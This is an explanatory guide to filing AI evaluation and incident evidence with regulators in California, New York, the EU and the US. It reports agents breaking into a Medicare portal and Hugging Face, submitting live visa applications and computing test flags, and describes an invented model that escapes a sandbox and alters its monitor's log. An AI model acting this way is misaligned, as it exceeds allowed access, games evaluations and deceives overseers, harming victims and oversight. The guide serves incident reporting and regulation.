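# Filing Confidential AI Evidence with Regulators

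## What it means to file AI evidence in confidence

A confidential filing is evidence that someone gives to a public authority on terms that keep it from general release. Companies in other industries have filed this way for decades. Drug makers give regulators their manufacturing methods, and banks show supervisors the loans that may go bad. In artificial intelligence, those with evidence to file are mostly developers of large models, outside evaluators, and employees who have seen something go wrong. They often hold the only good evidence of what a system can do or what it did on a particular day. Parts of that evidence would be costly or unsafe to publish.

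A confidential filing gives evidence to an authority whose staff may read it and act on it but may not share it freely. Publication makes the same evidence permanently available to everyone.

A private contract with an evaluator achieves less than either. A developer that hires an outside laboratory to test a model usually signs a non-disclosure agreement with it. The agreement binds only the signatories, and a regulator learns nothing unless the contract or a law lets the evaluator pass on the results. Some developers sign agreements directly with governments. Anthropic signed one with Singapore in October 2026 covering technical exchanges on model evaluation and incident response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. A public body receives information under such an agreement, but on terms it had to negotiate.

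A government classifies information when it judges that release would damage national security, and leaking classified information is generally a crime. A company cannot get that protection by marking its test results "confidential", because only an authorised official can classify information.

### Evaluation records and incident records

An evaluation record shows what a model did during testing. It contains the tests, the prompts (the testers' instructions to the model), the outputs, the scores and the settings. The settings include the model version, the tools it could use, the number of attempts it had and whether its safeguards were on. A score means little without them. For example, a model that fails a hacking task on its first attempt may solve it within a hundred, so a result of "failed" can be accurate but misleading if the record omits the number of attempts.

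Publishing a test can spoil it. Developers train models on text from the web, so a later model may have memorized any questions and answers that appear there, and its score would then measure recall. Some records also contain dangerous information. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen works only if the correct answer is real, so a successful output is part of the instructions. The prompts and software a developer uses to get the best results from its model may also be commercially valuable to a rival. Publishing only the scores rarely raises any of these problems.

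An incident record covers an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. It contains the logs, a timeline and an analysis of what went wrong. If the system is an agent, meaning it can act through tools such as a browser or a command line, the logs may list every command it ran and every reply it got. If the agent broke into a server, someone could use that list to repeat the break-in until the server's owner fixes the flaw. The logs may also contain personal data and business secrets from files that the agent opened. The victim therefore often has the most to lose if the record is released, but did not write it and may not know that it exists.

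### Trade secrets, public-records laws and confidentiality claims

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. American federal law and the European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets both use roughly this test. Unlike patents, trade secrets are not registered, and their protection ends once the information is public. Giving a document to an authority that has a duty to keep it confidential does not normally end that protection. Sending it unmarked to a general inbox is riskier, since a rival could later argue that the company had not taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A bad safety result is not a trade secret merely because disclosing it would embarrass the company.

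The worry about filing comes mainly from public-records laws, which let anyone request documents held by a public authority. The United States passed its Freedom of Information Act in 1966, and Australia passed its own in 1982. Requesters generally don't have to say why they want a document. These laws don't usually cover documents in a private company's files, but a journalist or competitor can request a copy held by a regulator. The usual exemptions protect trade secrets and other commercial information, personal privacy, law enforcement and national security, though some do not apply if the public interest in release is strong enough.

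A filer normally invokes an exemption by making a confidentiality claim, a statement that named parts of a document must not be disclosed, and supporting it with substantiation, the facts and reasons behind the claim. Authorities often also want a non-confidential version, a copy that replaces the protected passages with general descriptions. The authority or a court may reject the claim. Parliaments and courts also have their own powers to demand papers, even those that a public-records law exempts.

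### The Medicare portal notification

In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for the public health insurance scheme. It broke in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains why some accounts give that date.

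OpenAI found this only when it reviewed old runs after a separate incident in July, in which its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. In it, OpenAI explained that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public interface without an account or password, and that the agent had read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Staff first saw the email in a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the incident nine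 days after the email arrived.

Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed, at least 29 more before it wrote, and another nine before the news reached the top of the government. A working confidential channel could have shortened the last of these delays most. It would have a duty officer who reads filings at any hour and a rule on onward sharing, which is when the receiving authority passes a filed document to another body. OpenAI's email offered "supporting evidence"; with a secure channel, it could have attached the logs at once, and Services Australia might have confirmed the flaw sooner. Agreed terms on who announces what would also have helped, since government staff spent part of September worrying that OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

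The effect on the 29 days is harder to judge. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told The Straits Times that the company contacts an affected body once it is confident that something has happened, and he admitted that it should have been a lot faster here. A company needs less confidence before it writes if the channel accepts a rough first notice that the company can correct later. But OpenAI had no obligation to write at all, and a better channel would not have created one, so a deadline would probably have done more.

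No filing channel would have shortened the first 54 days, because nobody had yet noticed the intrusion. Services Australia had missed it too, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The breach itself seems to have had few consequences. More seriously, the flaw was apparently still there in mid-September, and any other intruder could have used it in the meantime. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. His figure is a round one, but even if the real interval is fifty times longer, four weeks is too long a delay in handling such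 a notice. The short interval is also a good reason not to publish a notice before the flaw is repaired.

### What secrecy buys

When a government promises to keep AI incident reports confidential, it learns more about incidents, and learns it sooner. The developer knows about an incident first, and sometimes nobody else would ever find out. If its report may reach a newspaper, a rival or a prosecutor, its lawyers will want to review every sentence, which takes time, and the report is likely to lose detail. Confidentiality removes some of those risks, so engineers can send a rough account in the first days, including guesses that may turn out wrong. But the public can no longer check what the company reported or what officials did about it.

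Australia's 2023 cyber strategy had already included limits on data sharing between agencies to encourage people to report attacks (BusinessLIVE, *Australia beefs up cyber defences after rise in attacks*, 2023). After the Medicare breach, a parliamentary committee proposed a use limit, which restricts the purposes for which an authority may use filed evidence. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators could not rely on information from compulsory reports to certain authorities when imposing penalties, but they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found.

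It is unclear whether a promise of confidentiality brings in more information. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, made a related argument about compulsory access to AI models. In a written reply reported in The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*, she said a rigid requirement might lead companies to limit their cooperation. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, and companies have an obvious interest in having governments believe it.

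There is also evidence that reporting can be slow for reasons confidentiality would not fix. Australian auditors found that Services Australia, the agency that OpenAI kept waiting, had reported 117 of its own 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. A public agency has no rivals or shareholders to fear, and this one was late because its internal assessments ran past the statutory limit of 30 days. Confidentiality may still improve what a company is willing to write down, which seems a better argument for it than speed.

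### The case for publication

Confidentiality protects the authority as well as the filer. The public knows about the unread email and the nine days because a senator asked for the papers and the government tabled them in November. If the papers had stayed confidential, Australians would have heard mainly about OpenAI's delay, which the Prime Minister had good reason to talk about, and much less about the government's own. The figure of 117 late reports out of 165 also comes from a published audit. An authority that has mishandled a warning is badly placed to decide whether anyone else should see it.

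Publicity also gets companies to talk. In September 2026, OpenAI discussed what it called the "wiki incident", another case of unintended behaviour by its AI, only after Reuters had reported on it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company then conceded that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and announced a framework for reporting such incidents, though some safety researchers doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough (Fortune, 2026). A sealed filing seems unlikely to have produced the same concession.

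Confidential filing also keeps evidence from people outside the authority who could use it. People in Singapore, other developers and the owners of similar websites do not learn from a confidential filing in Canberra that agents can get into statistics portals this way. Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, argued in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that tests should examine the paths agents take, not only whether they finish the task. Outside researchers cannot study those paths if every log stays sealed. They can instead use open collections such as the AI Incident Database, whose entry on the Medicare case relies on outside reports and is worded cautiously for that reason.

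Evidence also tends to stay confidential after the reasons for secrecy have passed. Describing a software flaw is mostly safe once the flaw is fixed, but someone then has to reopen the file, and neither the company nor the agency gains much by doing so. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) noted that the Australian government released the 18 recommendations from its "rapid review" of the Medicare incident without the findings. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the recommendations follow from what the reviewers found.

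None of this justifies publishing a working break-in method or a set of unspoiled test questions, but it does suggest that filers can defend secrecy for passages far more easily than for whole documents. In the Medicare case, the commands needed to stay secret until the repair was made. Disclosing the date of the breach, the date OpenAI found it and the general kind of data involved would have helped an attacker very little.

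### The calls for reporting rules

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his country and many others had asked the major AI firms for "full transparency immediately" when something happens, according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency*. He was describing early notice to governments, which is often what "transparency" means in this debate. A company could fully satisfy the request without the public learning anything.

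Lehane replied two days later, promising immediate alerts once OpenAI was confident of an incident. He gave no timetable and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. He added that some governments prefer a deep analysis first, while others want to know as soon as the company does. When OpenAI finds an incident in its review of old runs, it lets the affected organisation choose whether to be named. If the organisation chooses not to be, OpenAI publishes a general account. This respects the victim's interest, but it also lets an embarrassed agency stay anonymous.

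Australia has gone further, at least in its announcements. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that on 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations, promised compulsory reporting and an AI safety regulator with significant penalties, and said that legislation would follow in 2027. But the recommendation on reporting, as Bot Mutiny quoted it, is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is weaker than the headlines suggest. The parliamentary committee has since called for clear deadlines, but its proposals do not change the law either. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that for now they decided for themselves whether to notify.

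## Choosing where to file and by when

Anyone with AI evidence to file has to work out, in this order, their legal status, what happened or what a test measured, whether a duty to report applies, which authority takes the report, what it must contain and when it is due. Starting with the deadline tends to cause mistakes, because most AI reporting laws apply to only a few companies and a narrow class of events. Often nobody has a duty to file, and whoever holds the evidence has to decide whether to file anyway.

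### Who is filing

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) places duties on frontier developers, which the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's Attorney General would have to seek in court. Large frontier developers must also send summaries of their internal risk assessments, which small ones don't have to do.

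The European Union's AI Act applies its safety duties to smaller models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations for a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the office's Code of Practice, which sets out how a developer can comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

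An outside evaluator has no reporting duty under these laws, since it did not train the model. It can use California's public reporting form if its non-disclosure agreement allows, so it should have that permission written into the contract before testing starts. In Europe, its findings usually reach the AI Office through the developer because, under the Code, signatories include outside evaluators' reports with their own.

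The owner of a system that an agent breaks into also has no duty under the AI laws, though it may have to report the breach under cybersecurity or data-protection law.

### Whether the event is reportable

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gets into, alters or steals the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or bodily injury results;
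- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in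 a company's share price does not count as damage.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. They applied the definition to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and tried to get the answers. Three of the definition's four categories require kinds of harm that did not occur, so only the fourth, deception, could apply. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and used stolen information, but public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide it. The exception for tests that provoke deception arguably did not apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking. The hardest element to establish was increased catastrophic risk, since the breach injured nobody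 and cost fairly little. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

California officials also said the breach fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about it.

Arnold and Llerena object that this definition requires findings too early. The point of a report is to start an investigation, and a developer often cannot tell whether an agent was deceptive, or what the episode implies about future risk, until it has investigated. All three states also require very little in a report, which makes a narrow trigger harder to defend.

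In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights. This addition matters most for escaped agents, because so far they have damaged servers more than they have harmed people.

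The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as Kodama and Chen quote it, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model falls outside the reporting duty. The argument is weaker if the model is a new version of one already on sale, and OpenAI's notice to the EU suggests that at least one company preferred not to rely on that argument.

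A test result without an incident doesn't trigger an incident report in any of these places, but it may still have to go into a regular filing. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, and to send the state separate summaries about internal use. The EU receives fuller evaluation records in a model report.

### Filing in California, New York and Illinois

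California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file in confidence. An incident report has four required items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short, plain description;
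4. whether it arose from internal use of a frontier model.

None of these items requires logs, prompts or test results. A company can comply in half a page, which makes early filing easy but leaves Cal OES with little to investigate. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would want to know next: how hard the test environment was to escape, what the prompts rewarded, which safeguards were off, how the developer noticed the problem and how long that took. A filer that already has this information can include it voluntarily.

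The report is due within 15 days of discovering the incident, and the developer may amend it later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Depending on the danger, this may be the police or a public safety agency. A developer that has made an emergency call would be wise to send Cal OES the ordinary report as well, since the call may never reach the staff who handle AI incidents.

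The 24-hour rule has a gap if read literally. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, but most categories of critical safety incident require that someone has already been harmed. A model that has just tampered with a hospital's equipment might not meet the definition until a patient is hurt, though any sensible company would report it before then.

Large developers also have to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. SB 53 provides a separate confidential channel for these summaries and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. The channel matters because developers often use their most capable models internally for some time before release, but the company keeps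 the underlying evaluation records.

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely copies California's law, including the four required items and the 24-hour rule. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The main difference is the deadline. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a developer has 72 hours to report after determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second starting point prevents a company from delaying the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion.

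New York's penalties are also higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer can propose its own schedule for internal-use summaries, but the office must agree to it. Both kinds of filing are exempt from public-records requests in California and New York.

Both states let their agencies accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least as strict and the agency has formally designated it. The designated standard can be a guidance document. New York still requires developers to send it a copy of each incident report at the same time they send the report to the federal government.

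Illinois requires frontier developers to report the same four kinds of incident to the state, again with little more than a date and a brief summary. The deadline may differ from California's 15 days, so developers should check SB 315 for the Illinois deadline and start date.

### Filing with the European AI Office

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack.

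The July 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. They did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Under the Code, a signatory files a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and documents the evaluations and safeguards behind that judgement. The AI Office should have it by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first, and it has five business days to send a confirmed update. This is the fullest evaluation record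 that any of these regimes routinely collects.

Deadlines for serious incidents depend on the harm, and run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved. Kodama and Chen give them as follows:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

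The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause, any pattern in the developer's monitoring of the model, and what the developer has done or recommends. The developer must keep the documentation for at least five years. These requirements are far more demanding than California's four items, but staging the reports is sensible because few companies know the root cause by the fifth day. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still report without undue delay under the Act, but has no fixed number of days to do so.

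The AI Office can also ask for evidence. It prefers to start with an informal exchange with the developer, which it calls a technical compliance dialogue. If that fails, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission sent the first such requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings. One set covered model safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already in use. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined the informal dialogues.

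A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. There is no standard response time, so the deadline in the request applies. Ignoring the request or giving such an answer can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the answer is insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself.

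Before replying, the recipient should check which power the letter was sent under. The AI Office also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those systems, it can send a simple request, which the company may decline to answer. If the company does answer, it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply.

### What Washington demands

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, found the real one when the practice one failed to load, and submitted 20 applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

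The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up days earlier, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate delayed notification.

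This is an official demand, but it is hard to find a legal duty behind it. UA.News noted that the report of the statement included no penalties and no way to check compliance. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Two days later, its head, Jay Clayton, described a reporting process that was still in development, and the task force was considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. This suggests that developers were not already required to report. A company that sells to the federal government may still find the demand hard to refuse.

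The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in charge of designing the process. On 4 November he promised to publish the laws and regulations that apply to American AI laboratories "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Such a list would help developers find existing duties but could not create new ones. In November the task force also advised agencies to limit liability for companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

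*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is more useful to a filer, at least for now. The federal agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) published this voluntary document on 16 October. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition doesn't require harm or any effect on an outside party. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Anthropic's visa applications seem to meet the federal definition easily, but probably don't meet California's.

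Under Practice 9, which covers notifying the government, companies should first meet their legal duties, including any obligation to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA or law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The agencies then ask companies to voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it compromised. In Practice 8, the agencies ask the operator to notify anyone whose system the agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent used that system only to reach another.

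The definition excludes actions caused by an outsider's malicious instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page the agent reads. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company's co-founder, calls this a blind spot. A company whose server an agent has entered needs the warning just as much when an outsider directed the agent. The exclusion makes more sense for researchers who want to know when agents go wrong by themselves, and it doesn't override ordinary cybersecurity laws.

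According to the same article, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July went undetected for 72 days. Every fixed incident deadline described here starts when the developer discovers or learns something, so a company with poor monitoring could take 72 days to notice an incident and still file on time.

### Employees and members of the public

An employee may know of an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company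 has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the disclosure.

Cal OES isn't on that list of recipients, although it receives the company's own reports. An employee who sends evidence to Cal OES would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency. If the employee is worried about a danger but doesn't suspect a violation, the Attorney General is the safer recipient and takes these reports through a whistleblower hotline.

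Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for the same employees and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. This channel can work faster than a regulator when a manager doesn't know about the problem. It is less promising when senior managers have already made the decision at issue, even though SB 53 keeps a complaint from any officer or director accused in it.

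In Europe, the AI Office runs an online whistleblower tool where people can report directly, anonymously if they prefer, and answer follow-up questions. According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's whistleblowing directive has protected employees whose contracts fall under EU law since August 2026. Signatories of the Code have also promised not to retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. Kodama and Chen advise employees to see a lawyer before using any of these routes, including the internal ones, and note that many whistleblowing lawyers offer free first consultations.

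Members of the public can report a critical safety incident through Cal OES's portal, and the RAISE Act provides for the same in New York. The agencies in both states must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so an outsider should attach evidence that makes the report hard to dismiss. A business that builds on someone else's model has a stronger position in the EU, where it can lodge a formal complaint that the model's developer has broken the EU AI Act. The AI Office can use that complaint as grounds for an Article 91 request.

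### An invented incident: 1 March 2027

In this invented example, Larkmoor is a California AI company with annual revenue of $2 billion. It sells frontier models in the United States and Europe and has signed the Code. On Monday 1 March 2027, it is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased successor to its main model, with the usual safeguards off. Oakline, an outside evaluator, wrote the test. That afternoon, the new model gets out of its isolated environment through a badly configured network connection and enters the booking system of Pellan Freight, a shipping company with offices in Chicago and Rotterdam. It copies 3,000 booking records and a password file and leaves after two hours. Nobody is hurt, deliveries run on time, and Pellan spends $180,000 on repairs.

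Larkmoor's staff discover the intrusion at 10 am on Wednesday 3 March. At 4 pm on Friday 5 March they find that the agent also altered the activity log its monitor was reading.

On the Wednesday, Larkmoor has no clear duty to report in California. No one has died or been injured, and the damage is a tiny fraction of $1 billion. The altered log changes this, because it looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, and Oakline designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The remaining question is whether the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into companies and conceals it from its developer is more worrying than one that does so openly, but the Hugging Face decision suggests that California officials may apply a high threshold. Larkmoor's lawyers could reasonably decide either way.

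If the incident qualifies, the cautious California deadline is 18 March, 15 days after Larkmoor discovered the intrusion. Counting from the discovery of the altered log would give 20 March, but two extra days aren't worth a dispute over the deadline. In answering the form's question about why the incident qualifies, Larkmoor can state which parts of the definition it thinks are met and which it doubts.

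New York uses the same definition, and the later discovery probably starts the clock there, because Larkmoor had no facts pointing to any of the four categories before 4 pm on Friday. The 72 hours would then run through the weekend and end at 4 pm California time on Monday 8 March. Illinois raises the same legal question, but SB 315 sets its own deadline.

The break-in at another company is plausibly a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code, regardless of the altered log, so an initial report is due five days after 3 March, on Monday 8 March. Larkmoor could argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased model, but it would do better to file, because the model's predecessor is on the European market and the victim has an office in Rotterdam. If Larkmoor files on 8 March and the incident is still unresolved, its next update is due by 5 April. If it resolves the incident on 31 March,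 the final report is due by 30 May.

At the federal level, this is an SI control incident from the moment of discovery. Under the voluntary practices, Larkmoor should tell Pellan, meet any legal reporting duties, and then share the incident with CAISSI and SISC. The task force demands immediate disclosure, which suggests disclosing on 3 March. But its 120-day period for settling its approach ends in mid-February 2027, so a binding federal rule could conceivably exist by then.

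Suppose instead that the agent had changed the temperature of a refrigerated insulin shipment. In that case, Larkmoor should warn the health authorities and the police at once, and no later than 10 am on Thursday 4 March. If a patient had already been injured, the incident would almost certainly count in all three states as a loss of control that caused bodily injury.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Force | What triggers it | Recipient | Contents | Due |
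|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: incident | Law | Critical safety incident | Cal OES | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it arose from internal use | 15 days from discovery |
| California SB 53: imminent danger | Law | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | No set list | 24 hours from discovery |
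| California SB 53: internal use | Law, for large developers | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Cal OES, through a separate confidential channel | Summary of the assessment | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| New York RAISE Act: incident | Law from 1 January 2027 | Same definition as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Same four items as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours to an appropriate authority for imminent danger |
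| New York RAISE Act: internal use | Law from 1 January 2027, for large developers | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same office | Summary of the assessment | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Same definition as California | State agency | Little more than the date and a brief summary | As SB 315 provides |
| EU: model report | Code commitment, as a way to comply with the AI Act | Release of a model with systemic risk | AI Office | Model description, evaluations, safeguards, reasons for release | By release; confirmed updates within five business days |
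| EU: serious incident | Law, with fixed deadlines for Code signatories | Serious harm, infrastructure disruption or cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Chain of events, root cause, monitoring patterns, corrective measures | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm; updates every four weeks; final report 60 days after resolution |
| EU: Article 91 | Law | Formal request for information | AI Office | Whatever the request specifies | Date in the request |
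| US task force statement | Official demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Federal officials; process still in development in October 2026 | Not specified | "Immediately" |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practice 9 | Voluntary | SI control incident or near-miss | CAISSI and SISC | Unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them | After any legally required reports |

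## Preparing the evidence and delivering it

A short incident notice like California's needs a fuller supporting file that lets a sceptical official work out what the model did, repeat the measurement where possible, and see what is missing. If a developer starts assembling that file only when a regulator asks, some of the evidence will often no longer exist.

### What makes a test result checkable

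ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face breach, shows how misleading a score can be on its own. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Each ExploitGym task tells an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible through the specified flaw, so an honest agent could not score much above 70 per cent. But the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task, and as METR understood it, OpenAI did not check how they had obtained the flags. The agents could have submitted perfect scores, and held back only because they wrongly expected a grader to read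 their transcripts.

According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), some agents that seemed to succeed at long tasks had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. A regulator therefore needs the transcripts of successful runs as well as failed ones.

A usable evaluation record gives, for each result:

- an identifier for the exact model version, and whether customers or the developer's own staff use that version;
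- which safeguards were on, which tools the model had, how the testers sampled its outputs, and how much time and computing power each run could use;
- how many tasks and attempts there were, how the testers chose them, and which tasks turned out to be impossible;
- the elicitation effort, meaning the work that testers put into getting the model's best performance;
- the outcome of every run, including those that failed, crashed or ended early;
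- who or what graded the results, and how much of the grading a person checked.

The identifier matters because a developer may have a commercial reason to test one version of a model and sell another (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). An arbitrary serial number can tie a result to a version without revealing how the model works. Safeguards need the same care, because a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks will get a low hacking score that reflects its refusals, which a determined user may get past. Testers looking for the upper limit of a model's abilities therefore need a version without safeguards. Comparing its results with those of the normal version shows how much the safeguards achieve.

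The number of attempts affects both the chance of seeing a success and how much a run of failures proves. A model that succeeds in 3 per cent of independent attempts at a task has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If a model fails ten attempts out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row.

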